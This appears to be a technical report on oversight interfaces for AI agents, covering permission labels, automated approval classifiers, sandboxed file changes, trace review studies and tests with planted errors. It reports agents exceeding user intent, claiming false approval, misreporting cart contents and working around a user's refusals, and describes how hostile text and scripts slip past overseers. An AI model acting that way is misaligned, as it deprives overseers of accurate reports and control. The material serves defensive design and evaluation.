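The trace should distinguish "Approved by user after an 'ask' rule" from "Allowed by user's rule, nobody asked". Actions that no rule covers need their own label, such as "No rule applied". A model may have chosen the tool category that determines which rule applies. Yan built a working prototype, separate from the experiment, in which a model sorts tools into categories by reading their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. If a model put "archive message" in the wrong category, a label naming only the user's rule would make the model's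 mistake look like the user's.

### Automated approvers

An automated approver judges each action as it arrives, so nobody has to predict every case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Tools that can only read or search, and edits inside the project folder, run without a model checking them. Most other actions, including shell commands and web fetches, go to a classifier. Its first stage decides quickly and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about anything the first flagged and can let it through.

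On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though this sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something in the session as consent when it wasn't. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

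Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the share of synthetic attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% in tests with the safety company Apollo Research. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

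These results favour an automated approver over a typical person clicking through prompts. They are weaker evidence of how it compares with a careful person who has a good card, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The display should name the check that took place. "Passed by classifier" is accurate for a web fetch but would be false for an edit inside the project, which the classifier did not check. "Allowed by default: edit in project" is better for the edit. A refusal by the classifier should read "Blocked by classifier", because an agent or a later reviewer could mistake "permission denied" for the user's decision.

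After the auto mode classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The overseer may then get their first request in an hour, from an agent that keeps trying actions the classifier flags as dangerous. The first card should explain this, for example with "Auto mode has blocked the last 3 actions", and list the blocked actions.

### Batches and irreversible actions

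If the harness can hold back an action's effects, it can let the agent work and ask the overseer about the result later. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files, for this purpose. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but the original files stay the same until the user reviews and commits the changes. The agent cannot commit its own changes. It can see what each command did and return to an earlier state if something went wrong.

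Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the agents left them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and needed the user less.

If the agent asks only at the end, one early mistake can spread and force a restart. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead. Large batches are also hard to review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of the developers had difficulty with large changes or changes to several files. A reasonable compromise is to ask at the end of each part of a task, while the batch is still small enough to read.

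When a user clicks "approve all", the record should show one decision about the whole batch rather than a separate decision about each item. The label could be "Approved by user in a batch of 14, 11:20", with a note of which items the user opened. Opening an item doesn't prove that the user read it, but unopened items are worth checking again if something goes wrong.

Some effects cannot be held for batch review. YoloFS asks before an agent reads a sensitive file, because reading a password cannot be undone. In the practitioner study, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, yet leaked secrets accounted for 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed. A deletion may be easy to undo with a good backup, so whether an action is a read or a delete is a poor guide to whether the harness can reverse it.

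Emails, payments and deployments also reach beyond the files that YoloFS controls. The harness should ask before any of these go ahead, unless it can delay them long enough for the user to cancel. YoloFS's log already records whether an access was "blocked", "user-allowed" or "user-denied", which keeps automatic blocks separate from a person's decisions. For changes that haven't reached the original files, the interface can add the label "Held for review", so that nobody assumes they were approved just because the harness didn't ask about them.

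### Permissions in the publishing session

With these methods combined, the magazine's user would see only one request before the end of the proofreading:

| Action | What the harness does | Label in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling | Keeps the edits separate until the user reviews them | Held for review: 23 edits |
| Start the subagent | Has the classifier check the task | Passed by classifier |
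| Open the twelve pages | Has the classifier check each address | Passed by classifier |
| Deploy the article | Shows the user the trusted card | Refused by user, 10:12 |

The agent always needs to ask the overseer before the deployment, because nobody can fully undo it and the user has forbidden publication. An earlier "allow" rule for deployments shouldn't override the user's newer, more specific instruction.

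The user also needs a way to set how far a refusal applies. After one interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued in another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their limits. The card could offer both "Don't deploy now" and "Don't publish this article by any route". If the user chose the second, the harness would record a rule covering uploads and emails as well as the deployment tool. It would label later blocks "Blocked by user's rule, 10:12", and the user would not have to refuse the same thing again.

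## Reviewing a long session

Many mistakes never trigger an approval request. An agent can misread a price, skip half of a list or misspell a name without taking any action that needs permission. The overseer has to find these mistakes afterwards, often hours later, by judging whether a result is right without having watched the steps that led to it.

### Magentic-UI

Much of the evidence on this task comes from studies of one system. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source interface from Microsoft Research for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan and gives each step to a specialist agent, such as one that operates a browser or writes programs. The software treats the user as another member of the team, so the Orchestrator can also ask the user for help, for example with solving a CAPTCHA.

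The user can edit the plan before it runs, take over the browser, run several tasks at once, and save a plan that worked. An "action guard" determines which actions need approval. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. For a "maybe" action, such as clicking a button, a separate model determines whether approval is needed.

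The interface groups the agent's actions under the steps of the plan and collapses each group when the step is complete. Screenshots of the browser appear beside the text, and an icon next to each action opens its screenshot. The user can check the final answer by opening the steps or by asking the agent follow-up questions. Asking is easier, but the reply comes from the same system that produced the answer.

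### The log and the cart

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this interface and possible replacements. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

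The aquarium errors were small and easy to miss. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none got the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

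The log entry was the agent's description of its work, but the restaurant will deliver what is in the cart. Correctly labeling the agent as the entry's author wouldn't have revealed the missing item. The participant needed to look at the cart. A harness could help by reading the cart page after the last step and showing "Cart page, 14:05: 2 items" beside the agent's claim of three. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that keeping a human in the loop is meaningful only if the human can independently see what is happening in it.

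Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Others had their own idea of what was good enough. One participant noticed that the list had only five of the six tuna recipes and accepted it.

The right answer can also depend on preferences that the user never stated. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. An automatic check would need to know which price the user wanted.

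### Three summaries of the same kind of trace

Participants in the first study found the full trace long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers made three shorter summaries by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links from its phrases to screenshots.
- The specification listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right, such as a search for Friday trains if the user asked for a Friday fare. An assumption is a choice the agent made without instructions, such as leaving guests out of a museum membership.

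Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and were returning to the finished result. They judged two wrong results and one right one with each summary. The original trace was always available.

| Summary | Wrong results caught | Right results judged correctly | Average time on wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
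| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each summary design had its own three tasks, so the specification may have scored best because its errors were easier to find. Its users also took longest over the wrong results and consulted the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of its advantage could therefore come from extra checking. After the study had begun, the researchers also decided to accept "insufficient information" as a correct response for some tasks.

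Participants' comments suggest why the list might help. They liked seeing the assumptions because these reminded them of other choices the agent could have made. One preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two summaries made the result seem more certain than it was. But some felt lost without the order of events, and one found the list so confusing that they went through the whole trace anyway.

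### Faster, and surer when wrong

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the outcome was unknown, and a red X meant the evidence contradicted the requirement.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the tasks had wrong results. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

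| Measure | Old display | New display | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence overall (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |

The effect size here is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

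For accuracy, that range runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so a designer can't conclude from the study whether the new display helps people judge results. The 73% and 77% are 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display, so the whole difference in accuracy came from two right results that people rejected with the old display.

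Even the catch rate is uncertain. If the judgements were independent, 13 of 24 would be consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. Judgements by the same person are probably not independent, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

The interval for time includes zero, so the faster error-finding may be chance. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero, and it is the only one of the nine intervals in the results that does. Among nine comparisons, one will fairly often exclude zero by luck. The confidence result is also based on just 11 missed errors with each display. The increase in confidence is a warning worth taking seriously, because other studies have found confident people missing errors, but it needs a larger test.

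Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge their study's low statistical power. They also suggest that free access to the web may have narrowed the difference between the displays, since many participants did the task themselves. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Why a reasonable process is reassuring

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

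A sensible plan is some evidence that the answer is right. Participants also caught errors by reading the process, which is a good way to find a missing step. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, although the task required it.

Reading the agent's plan is a poor way to find a step that went wrong. "Look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and compare with the annual pass" is the right method for the aquarium question, and it reads the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 97% chance of succeeding. At least one step will fail about 26% of the time, and the plan will look just as good when that happens.

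People may also compare the agent's plan with what they would have done. One participant found the process reasonable because "I could follow a similar process as it did." A person following a familiar plan usually notices if a page won't load or a number is missing, and reviewers can easily assume the agent was just as careful.

The mere presence of evidence had a similar effect. Participants accepted wrong results because they could see that each criterion had supporting material, which they sometimes didn't fully open. This fits the earlier finding that even random citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers.

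The green check marks in the third study added to the problem. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as complete still got a check mark. Each mark was therefore a claim by the agent, shown in a style people associate with an independent test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest the marks may have contributed to the higher confidence. One participant complained that a check mark made the system seem completely certain.

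An interface should show who made each check mark, as it would for any other claim. "Agent reports: 3 items in cart" and "Harness read cart page: 2 items" can appear side by side, but only the second should get a check mark or a cross from the harness. If a second model judges the requirements, the mark should show the model's name and what it examined, because a model that read only the trace would have confirmed the three items. When nobody has checked a requirement, the interface can leave the box empty for the overseer to fill in.

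The list of assumptions should also be labelled with its author. A person wrote it in these studies, but a real product would probably use a model, which can miss some of its own assumptions. Some participants were suspicious of very short lists. A heading such as "Assumptions the agent reported" is more accurate than "Assumptions", which implies that the list is complete.

### Checks that can reveal a mistake

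A person can put effort into checking and still learn nothing about the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, meaning it passed the supplied tests but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

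Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it.

Few of these failures came from doing nothing. The table follows the 71 cases through the main route to a correct fix.

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
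| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest loss was between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work.

A useful check would give a different result if the work were wrong. In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the example again or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

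Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although they must have spent some of the extra time making the fix. After they saw the results of their first three solutions, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made additional checks about as often as before, so the improvement seems to have come from better checks. Practice could also explain the improvement, and the defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

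Programming skill was associated with success, but experience with agents was not. Beginning programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. When judging a result requires specialist knowledge, an interface can help by listing the untested requirements, but it may also need to send the result to someone who can judge it.

These were short tasks with planted defects, and the trace studies were also artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying on such tasks or on theory, which leaves it disconnected from how people work.

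### Supervising several agents

People often review long sessions because they have been busy with other agents. Participants in the first trace study wanted to do other work while the agent ran, partly because it was slow. Mozannar and colleagues see multitasking as one of the main benefits of agents, and people's ability to oversee them all as the main limit.

Robotics researchers have studied this limit for more than twenty years. In a 2004 paper, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple formula for the number of robots that one person can control:

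*FO* = *AT* / *IT*

*FO* is the fan-out, or number of robots. *AT* is the activity time, how long a robot works effectively after receiving a command. *IT* is the interaction time, how long the person spends on a robot each time. If an agent works effectively for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can keep four agents busy.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: finding the robot that needs attention, recalling its goals and problems, deciding what to do, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots rises. If returning to an unfamiliar session requires three minutes of rereading on top of the three minutes spent deciding, the same person can manage only two agents.

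The formula's result also depends on the kind of attention required. *FleetScape* (2026) used the formula to choose fleet sizes for a study of drone pilots. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Responding to a take-off took about five seconds, but replanning a route took 51. The formula would give more than 50 drones per pilot if every interaction were a take-off, but five if every interaction were a new route.

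Actual limits vary just as widely. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance levelled off at about eight robots in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, but did not level off in some other tasks. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), one commander completed missions with a swarm of 100, although the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. That commander was directing a swarm on a shared mission, which is very different from checking 100 separate pieces of work.

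The basic formula leaves out the time that machines spend waiting. The course slides *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) list three kinds of delay. A vehicle waits while the operator solves its problem, deals with other vehicles, or has yet to respond to a new situation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that this last delay reduced estimated capacity by 36% compared with a model that ignored waiting, even though the vehicles were highly automated.

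Developers who run several coding agents have the same problem. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 of them, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. The developers sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question they hadn't seen, and one couldn't remember what task they had given an agent in another window.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which plans tasks so that agents don't edit the same files, keeps a log of each session, and shows on one dashboard which agents are running, finished or waiting. Sixteen developers used it for one set of six small coding jobs and worked without it on another. With ParallelPilot, they ran an average peak of 3.3 agents, up from 2.3, and completed 63% more jobs per minute. Their ratings for noticing when an agent finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7.

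Their sense of control (3.9 and 4.3) and their ratings of how well they could redirect an agent (3.9 and 4.1) hardly changed, and neither difference was statistically significant. The study also left out code review, so the 63% measures how quickly people got jobs implemented, not how quickly they could have checked them properly. One developer preferred working without the tool and felt that using it meant "not thinking as hard."

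One weakness of fan-out as a target is that an overseer who skims has a shorter interaction time and so appears able to manage more agents. But overseers can't read everything either. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. A person who reads every word can't keep up with even one agent while it is generating text at that speed.

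A team should therefore base the number of agents on how long a proper review takes. If an agent finishes a piece of work every 30 minutes and each piece takes 15 minutes to check, two agents will take up all of the overseer's time. The dashboard should show "finished" and "reviewed" as separate statuses. In ParallelPilot, the developer inspects a finished task and confirms it before dependent work begins. A harness could go further and start no new tasks while several results await review.

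### A review procedure

The evidence supports starting a review with the result and then reading selectively. No experiment has tested the following order as a whole.

1. **Check the outcome.** Before reading the agent's explanation, look at the file, cart, website or sent message itself, by a route the agent doesn't control. Compare it with the original request. For each requirement, think of what would look different if the agent had failed, and look for that.
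2. **Check the assumptions.** Write down two or three choices that could change the answer, then read the agent's list. Making one's own list first helps because, as a participant in the second trace study complained, an agent's citations lead the reader along the agent's own path. Look also for what the agent searched for and didn't find.
3. **Check the steps that rest on outside content.** Follow the source links from important claims to web pages, other people's files and subagents' reports. Read the original passage and enough of its surroundings to know what it refers to.
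4. **Search the raw record.** Use it to settle anything the earlier checks left open, such as a difference between the agent's claim and the state of the world. Search by time, author or type of action, since few people can read the whole record with care.

An overseer who looks at the outcome first can compare the agent's account with it before being reassured by a plausible process. This order also saves time when the work is clearly wrong, because the overseer can send it back at once and use the record to find the cause.

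Some harm doesn't appear in the outcome, such as when an agent produces a perfect report but also sends a password to a stranger. So even when the result looks right, the overseer should search the record for every action that sent something outside the project or read sensitive files. The harness can list these actions from the tool calls, without using the agent's description of them.

When someone opens a finished session, the interface can support the procedure by showing the user's request and the current state of the result first, with the agent's summary below. It should then save the review as a separate item that lists what the person opened and when. With only the label "Reviewed by user", a later reader could assume that someone had checked everything.

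### Reviewing the publishing session

At 10:12 in the magazine session, the user refused to deploy the harbour article and chose to block publication by any route. Suppose the user returns at 14:00 and the agent's last message, sent at 10:15, reads "23 corrections made. All 12 links work. The article has approval and is ready to publish."

The user first checks the outcome by opening the magazine's public website in their own browser. The article isn't there, which is what they intended. They then compare the original text with the corrected version. The spelling is right, but one of the 23 corrections has changed a sentence quoted from a nineteenth-century harbour master's letter.

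The links are also part of the outcome. Running the link checker again would be a weak check because it tests only whether each page loads. The harness has recorded the title of each linked page, and the user compares these titles with the article. Eleven match, but the twelfth link, which should lead to a local museum, leads to a page titled "Cheap ferry tickets".

The agent changed the quotation apparently because it assumed it could edit quoted text like the rest of the article. The user had never asked it to leave quotations alone, and its list of assumptions mentions British spelling but not this choice. The user searches the comparison for quotation marks and finds no other altered quotations.

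The user next checks the claims that rest on outside content. The user's refusal stopped the deployment but didn't correct the false claim of approval, which the agent has repeated in its last message. The claim's source link leads to the port authority's notice about the dredging survey. The user tells the agent that nobody has approved the article, to keep the claim out of saved notes and later sessions.

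The user now needs the raw record only to check whether the agent tried another way to publish after the refusal. They filter it for actions after 10:12 that sent anything outside the project folder and find none. They accept 22 corrections, restore the quotation and replace the museum link. The harness saves the review as "User, 14:00–14:20: compared all edits, checked 12 page titles, opened 1 source, searched outside actions after 10:12".

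## Testing whether the interface works

A team that has to accept or reject an oversight interface needs to watch people use it, because a careful design can still fail in practice. The test should answer four separate questions:

- Can people name an item's author?
- Do they catch planted errors?
- Do they refuse harmless actions?
- Does their confidence match their accuracy?

A test should report separately whether overseers can tell who wrote what, whether they catch planted errors, and whether the agent still gets its work done. An overseer who refuses everything will catch every planted error, but the agent will get nothing done. Another may name every author correctly and still approve a harmful deployment.

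### Hits, false alarms and calibration

The hit rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that the overseer refuses or flags. The remaining harmful or wrong items are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless or correct items that the overseer refuses or flags.

Overall accuracy combines the two rates and can hide which one changed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct version and a version that broke one requirement, such as the budget, and the customer reviews on display always contained the evidence of the error. When the assistant gave no account of its work, the models caught 99% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 39% of the correct ones. When it described its checks in detail, they caught 100% and rejected 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to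 70% because the models rejected more correct recommendations, even though they were no worse at finding errors.

In those runs, the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described. Adding the name cut the false alarm rate by up to 32 percentage points. The result comes from models on a narrow task, but it is a reason to label what each item in a trace is about, as well as who wrote it.

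Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell harmful from harmless, called sensitivity (*d′*), from the readiness to refuse, called the criterion (*c*). With hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose overseers catch 67% of harmful requests and refuse 10% of harmless ones with the old interface, but catch 90% and refuse 33% with the new one. Sensitivity is about 1.7 in both cases, so the new interface has made people more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. It may still be worthwhile if a miss does far more harm than a needless refusal.

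The same measures work for authorship. The tester can pause a session at unpredictable moments, show an item without its label, and ask who wrote it. The worst confusion is crediting the user with someone else's words, so the hit rate is the share of the user's items that people attribute to the user, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other items that they attribute to the user.

When a test asks overseers who wrote a message, "not sure" should be one of the answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) included that option when it tested whether people could tell AI from humans. It also scored each participant separately, in case an average near chance hid a few people who were good at the task. Interface tests should do the same, mainly because a good average can hide an overseer who constantly confuses authors.

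Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If an overseer reports 90% confidence in each of 40 decisions, about 36 should be right. If only 28 are, the overseer is overconfident by 20 points. Overseers should also be less confident when they are wrong, so that they know which decisions to check again. One of Chen's models had an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it, too close to show which decisions were wrong. The tester should separately report overseers' confidence in decisions where they missed an error, because one of the trace studies found signs that a new display had raised that confidence.

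### The permission game

The largest public set of human approval decisions comes from a browser game. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analyses over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. The average player missed about one threat in three.

Wauters supports this with a "mean accuracy" of 66.3% but gives no formula. The figure appears to be each player's hit rate, averaged over players, since 100 minus 66.3 is 33.7. If so, it doesn't count the safe commands that players blocked. If it is instead the share of all decisions that were correct, it would be a very poor score, because about 34% of the commands were threats and a player who approved everything would get about 66% of decisions right.

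The post also reports that 35.2% of players caught every threat. But the average run had only about ten decisions, three or four of them about threats. Someone with a 66% chance of catching each threat would catch them all by luck in 19–29% of runs. Some players also caught every threat by blocking nearly every command. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

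The game is more useful for comparing commands that players saw under the same conditions. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of commands that read files outside the project, such as stored passwords. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs a script stored in the project, and this script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in the history just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. An approval card should therefore show the script itself, since many people won't look for it in the history.

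Players also often blocked some harmless commands. For example, 45% blocked a command to delete a folder of build output, which is a routine task for programmers. Another command displayed the user's shell settings file, and 45.9% approved it. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the user keeps passwords in the file. A tester should decide the right answer to each item in advance and drop any item that has none.

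The game can't show how often overseers miss threats at work. Players knew it was a test and risked nothing, and they had 60 seconds, according to Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue*. Real overseers might do better with more time, but threats at work are much rarer, and people miss rare targets more often. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this pattern, called the prevalence effect, in people who label data. Players' miss rates rose towards the end of runs, which Wauters acknowledges could mean fatigue or just a rush to beat the clock.

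### When harm is rare

In this example with assumed numbers, an overseer gets 200 requests a day, and 1 in 500 is harmful. The overseer catches 67% of the harmful requests and refuses 10% of the harmless ones.

- Harmful requests: 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4 a day
- Harmful requests approved: 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.132 a day, or one every 7.6 days
- Harmful requests refused: 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.268 a day
- Harmless requests refused: 199.6 × 0.10 = 19.96 a day
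- Share of refusals that are correct: 0.268 ÷ (0.268 + 19.96) = 1.3%

About one refusal in 75 prevents harm, and an overseer who keeps finding that refusals were unnecessary may well start to approve more actions. The assumed hit rate is also generous. If overseers had the 13.6% hit rate of Anthropic's paid testers, a harmful action would get through about every three days.

Halving the number of prompts can help or hurt, depending on which ones are removed. In the table, any action without a prompt runs automatically.

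| Change | Requests per day | One harmful action gets through every | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 7.6 days | 1.3% |
| Drop half at random | 100 | 3.8 days | 1.3% |
| Drop 100 harmless requests | 100 | 7.6 days | 2.6% |
| Drop 100 harmless requests, and the hit rate rises to 80% | 100 | 12.5 days | 3.1% |

The benefit in the last row depends on people paying more attention when they see fewer prompts, which is plausible but which the team has to measure. Most refusals are wrong in every row because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% in the original example would raise the share of correct refusals far more, to about 12%.

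Any real filter will let some harmful actions run without asking the overseer. If it lets through a share *m* of them, and the overseer catches a share *H* of the rest, the two together stop (1 − *m*)*H* of all harmful actions. With *H* at 80%, the new arrangement beats the old 67% only if *m* is below about 16%. A filter that missed 17%, as Anthropic's classifier did in a small sample, would roughly break even. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore proposes measuring detection from end to end, counting gaps in automated monitoring, the monitors' mistakes and the human reviewers' mistakes together.

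### How many planted errors

Suppose overseers catch all 30 planted errors. If the true miss rate is *p* and the results are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This is about 4% for a miss rate of 10%, and 5% for a miss rate of 9.5%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%. In the worked example, a 10% miss rate would still let a harmful action through every 25 days.

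The upper limit on the miss rate after *n* errors with no misses is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 errors with no misses.

A team can also set the maximum miss rate from the harm it is willing to accept. If it can tolerate missing one harmful action a month, and 0.4 arrive each day, the miss rate must be below 1 ÷ (0.4 × 30), or 8.3%. To demonstrate that, overseers must catch all of 35 planted errors, or 72 of 74.

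These calculations assume that the decisions are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. If ten people each judge the same three errors, the test has 30 decisions but covers only three errors. If one person makes all 30 decisions, the test provides little evidence about how that person's colleagues would perform. The tester should include a range of people and errors, and report results for each person and each type of error.

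### Running the test with people

Participants should have the same skills and duties as the real overseers. Half of them, chosen at random, can use the new interface while the rest use the current one, because a hit rate of 70% with the new interface is hard to interpret unless we know the rate with the current one.

Each planted error should have a harmless counterpart that differs only in the relevant fact, as in Chen and colleagues' design. For the magazine, both versions could show a request to deploy the harbour article. In one, the user's only instruction is "do not publish". In the other, the user has since typed "Fine to publish now". An overseer who refuses both probably isn't reading the instructions.

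The planted errors should include false claims of approval, extra recipients, outside text that imitates the user, and things the agent left out. Omissions are easy to forget when writing a test. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. Model reviewers, by contrast, were especially bad at noticing omissions. Language models can help find a broken approval card before the test begins, but they are a poor substitute for human participants.

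Choosing how often harmful requests should appear is harder. At the true rate of 1 in 500, showing an overseer 30 of them would take 15,000 requests, or 75 working days. As a practical compromise, researchers can first compare designs in a short test with many harmful requests, then use the best design in ordinary work for a few weeks. If about 1 request in 50 is a planted harmful one, an overseer sees 30 of them in 1,500 requests. This second stage will probably still underestimate the real miss rate because harmful requests are more common than they would really be. Overseers should agree to planted tests in advance without knowing when they will come, and the harness must block every planted harmful action even if someone approves it.

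The tester should also record how much work people do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both systems to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

When an overseer misses a problem, the tester needs to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates whether the right information was available from whether the person noticed it and how they interpreted it. If the extra recipient wasn't on the card, the team has to fix the card's data. If it was there but nobody saw it, the team has to change the layout. If overseers saw it and assumed the user had asked for it, the card should quote the user's instruction.

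The team should write down its limits for all four measures before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept a high miss rate because the participants liked the design.

### Technical checks

Some requirements don't depend on the overseer's judgement, so software can test them before any participant arrives and again at every release. One failure is enough to reject the interface until the team fixes the problem.

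To check that every item has a recorded author, a tester can run a scripted session in which they know who wrote each piece. The session should include pasted text, nested subagents, a summary, an automatic notice and a takeover by the user. The tester then compares the log with the script. "Writer unknown" can be a valid entry, but an empty field or a wrong name is a failure.

*Content cannot write to the trusted region.* Testers send hostile text through every channel, including file names, session titles, web pages and tool errors. They also try control characters, very long names, copied labels and subagents called "User". They then compare the trusted region with what the harness intended to draw. The only outside text there should be names that carry the harness's own labels.

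*A changed action voids its approval.* The tester approves an action, changes one detail and tries to run it. The tester repeats this for every argument, for the contents of any attached file, and for the version of whatever the action affects. The harness should refuse each time. It should also refuse an approval that has expired, has already been used, or has been restored by a rollback.

The tester should also press the stop button while a subagent is working and a file is half written. Every agent should stop, and the file should be either complete or unchanged.

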